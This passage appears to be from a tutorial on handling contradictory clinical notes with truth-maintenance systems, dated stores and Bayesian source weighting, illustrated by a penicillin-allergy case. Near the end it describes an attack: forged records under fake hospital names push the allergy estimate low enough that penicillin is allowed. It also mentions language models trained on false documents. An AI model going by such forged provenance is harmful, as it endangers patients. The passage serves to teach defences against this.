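These designs do different jobs, so a clinic can combine several of them:

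| Design | What it stores | How it finds a conflict | How it resolves one | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMS | beliefs and their justifications | both sides are IN | marks one assumption OUT | needs a policy for choosing |
| ATMS | the smallest sets of notes behind each belief | looks for nogoods | keeps both views | very long labels |
| verify and refute | rules, facts and the model's answers | a claim has both support and a refutation | leaves it open | many model calls |
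| negation check | nothing | two answers don't fit together | picks a side or abstains | four or five calls per question |
| weight editing | an altered model | has no means of finding one | favours the new fact | missed consequences and lost history |
| dated store with retrieval | facts with dates and sources | compares entries | uses dates and sources | a database and longer prompts |

A reasonable design for the clinic uses a dated store, an ATMS and a Bayesian estimate of each source's reliability:

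1. **Store.** The program saves each note with its author, date and origin, and never overwrites one. Note 1 is a doctor's record of an allergy from 2019, and note 2 is a nurse's entry from 2026 that denies it.
2. **Find the conflict.** The program marks A as both asserted and denied, and records {1, 2} as a nogood. A language model can help to match notes with different wording, though it will miss some.
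3. **Derive.** The labels show that erythromycin depends on notes 1 and 3, and that the blood group depends only on note 4.
4. **Weigh the sources.** With the doctor right 90% of the time and the nurse 70%, Bayes's theorem again gives a credence of 0.79 in the allergy.
5. **Decide.** The clinic allows penicillin only if its credence in an allergy is below 1%. The program therefore rules it out, uses the set {1, 3, 4} for tonight's prescription and requests an allergy test.
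6. **Answer.** The doctor reads that the patient should get erythromycin, that a 2019 note and a 2026 note disagree about penicillin, and that the blood group is O. The program inserts the sentence about the disagreement itself, because language models often leave such warnings out.

If the clinic withdraws note 2 in March, the warning disappears and the credence rises to 0.9, with no need to retrain or edit the language model.

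Now suppose an attacker adds three records that deny the allergy, each under a different hospital's name and with a plausible date. The program assumes that each hospital is 90% accurate and that the records are independent, so it divides the odds of an allergy by nine three times. The odds fall from 27:7 to 1:189, a credence of about 0.5%, and the program now allows penicillin. If the program had been told that the records shared one origin, it would have divided by nine only once. The credence would have been 30%, and the program would still not allow penicillin.

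The program detects the contradiction and warns the doctor in either case, but it wrongly relies on provenance that the attacker wrote. Digital signatures would stop a stranger from posing as a hospital, but they wouldn't stop three real hospitals from importing the same faulty file. Asking a language model to verify the claim wouldn't help if it concerned a patient's private information. If the claim were public, the model may already have been trained on the same false documents.

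A patient with no genuine allergy note is at greater risk, because the three false records would agree with everything else on file. None of these methods would find a contradiction, and only evidence from outside the records, such as an allergy test, could expose the error.
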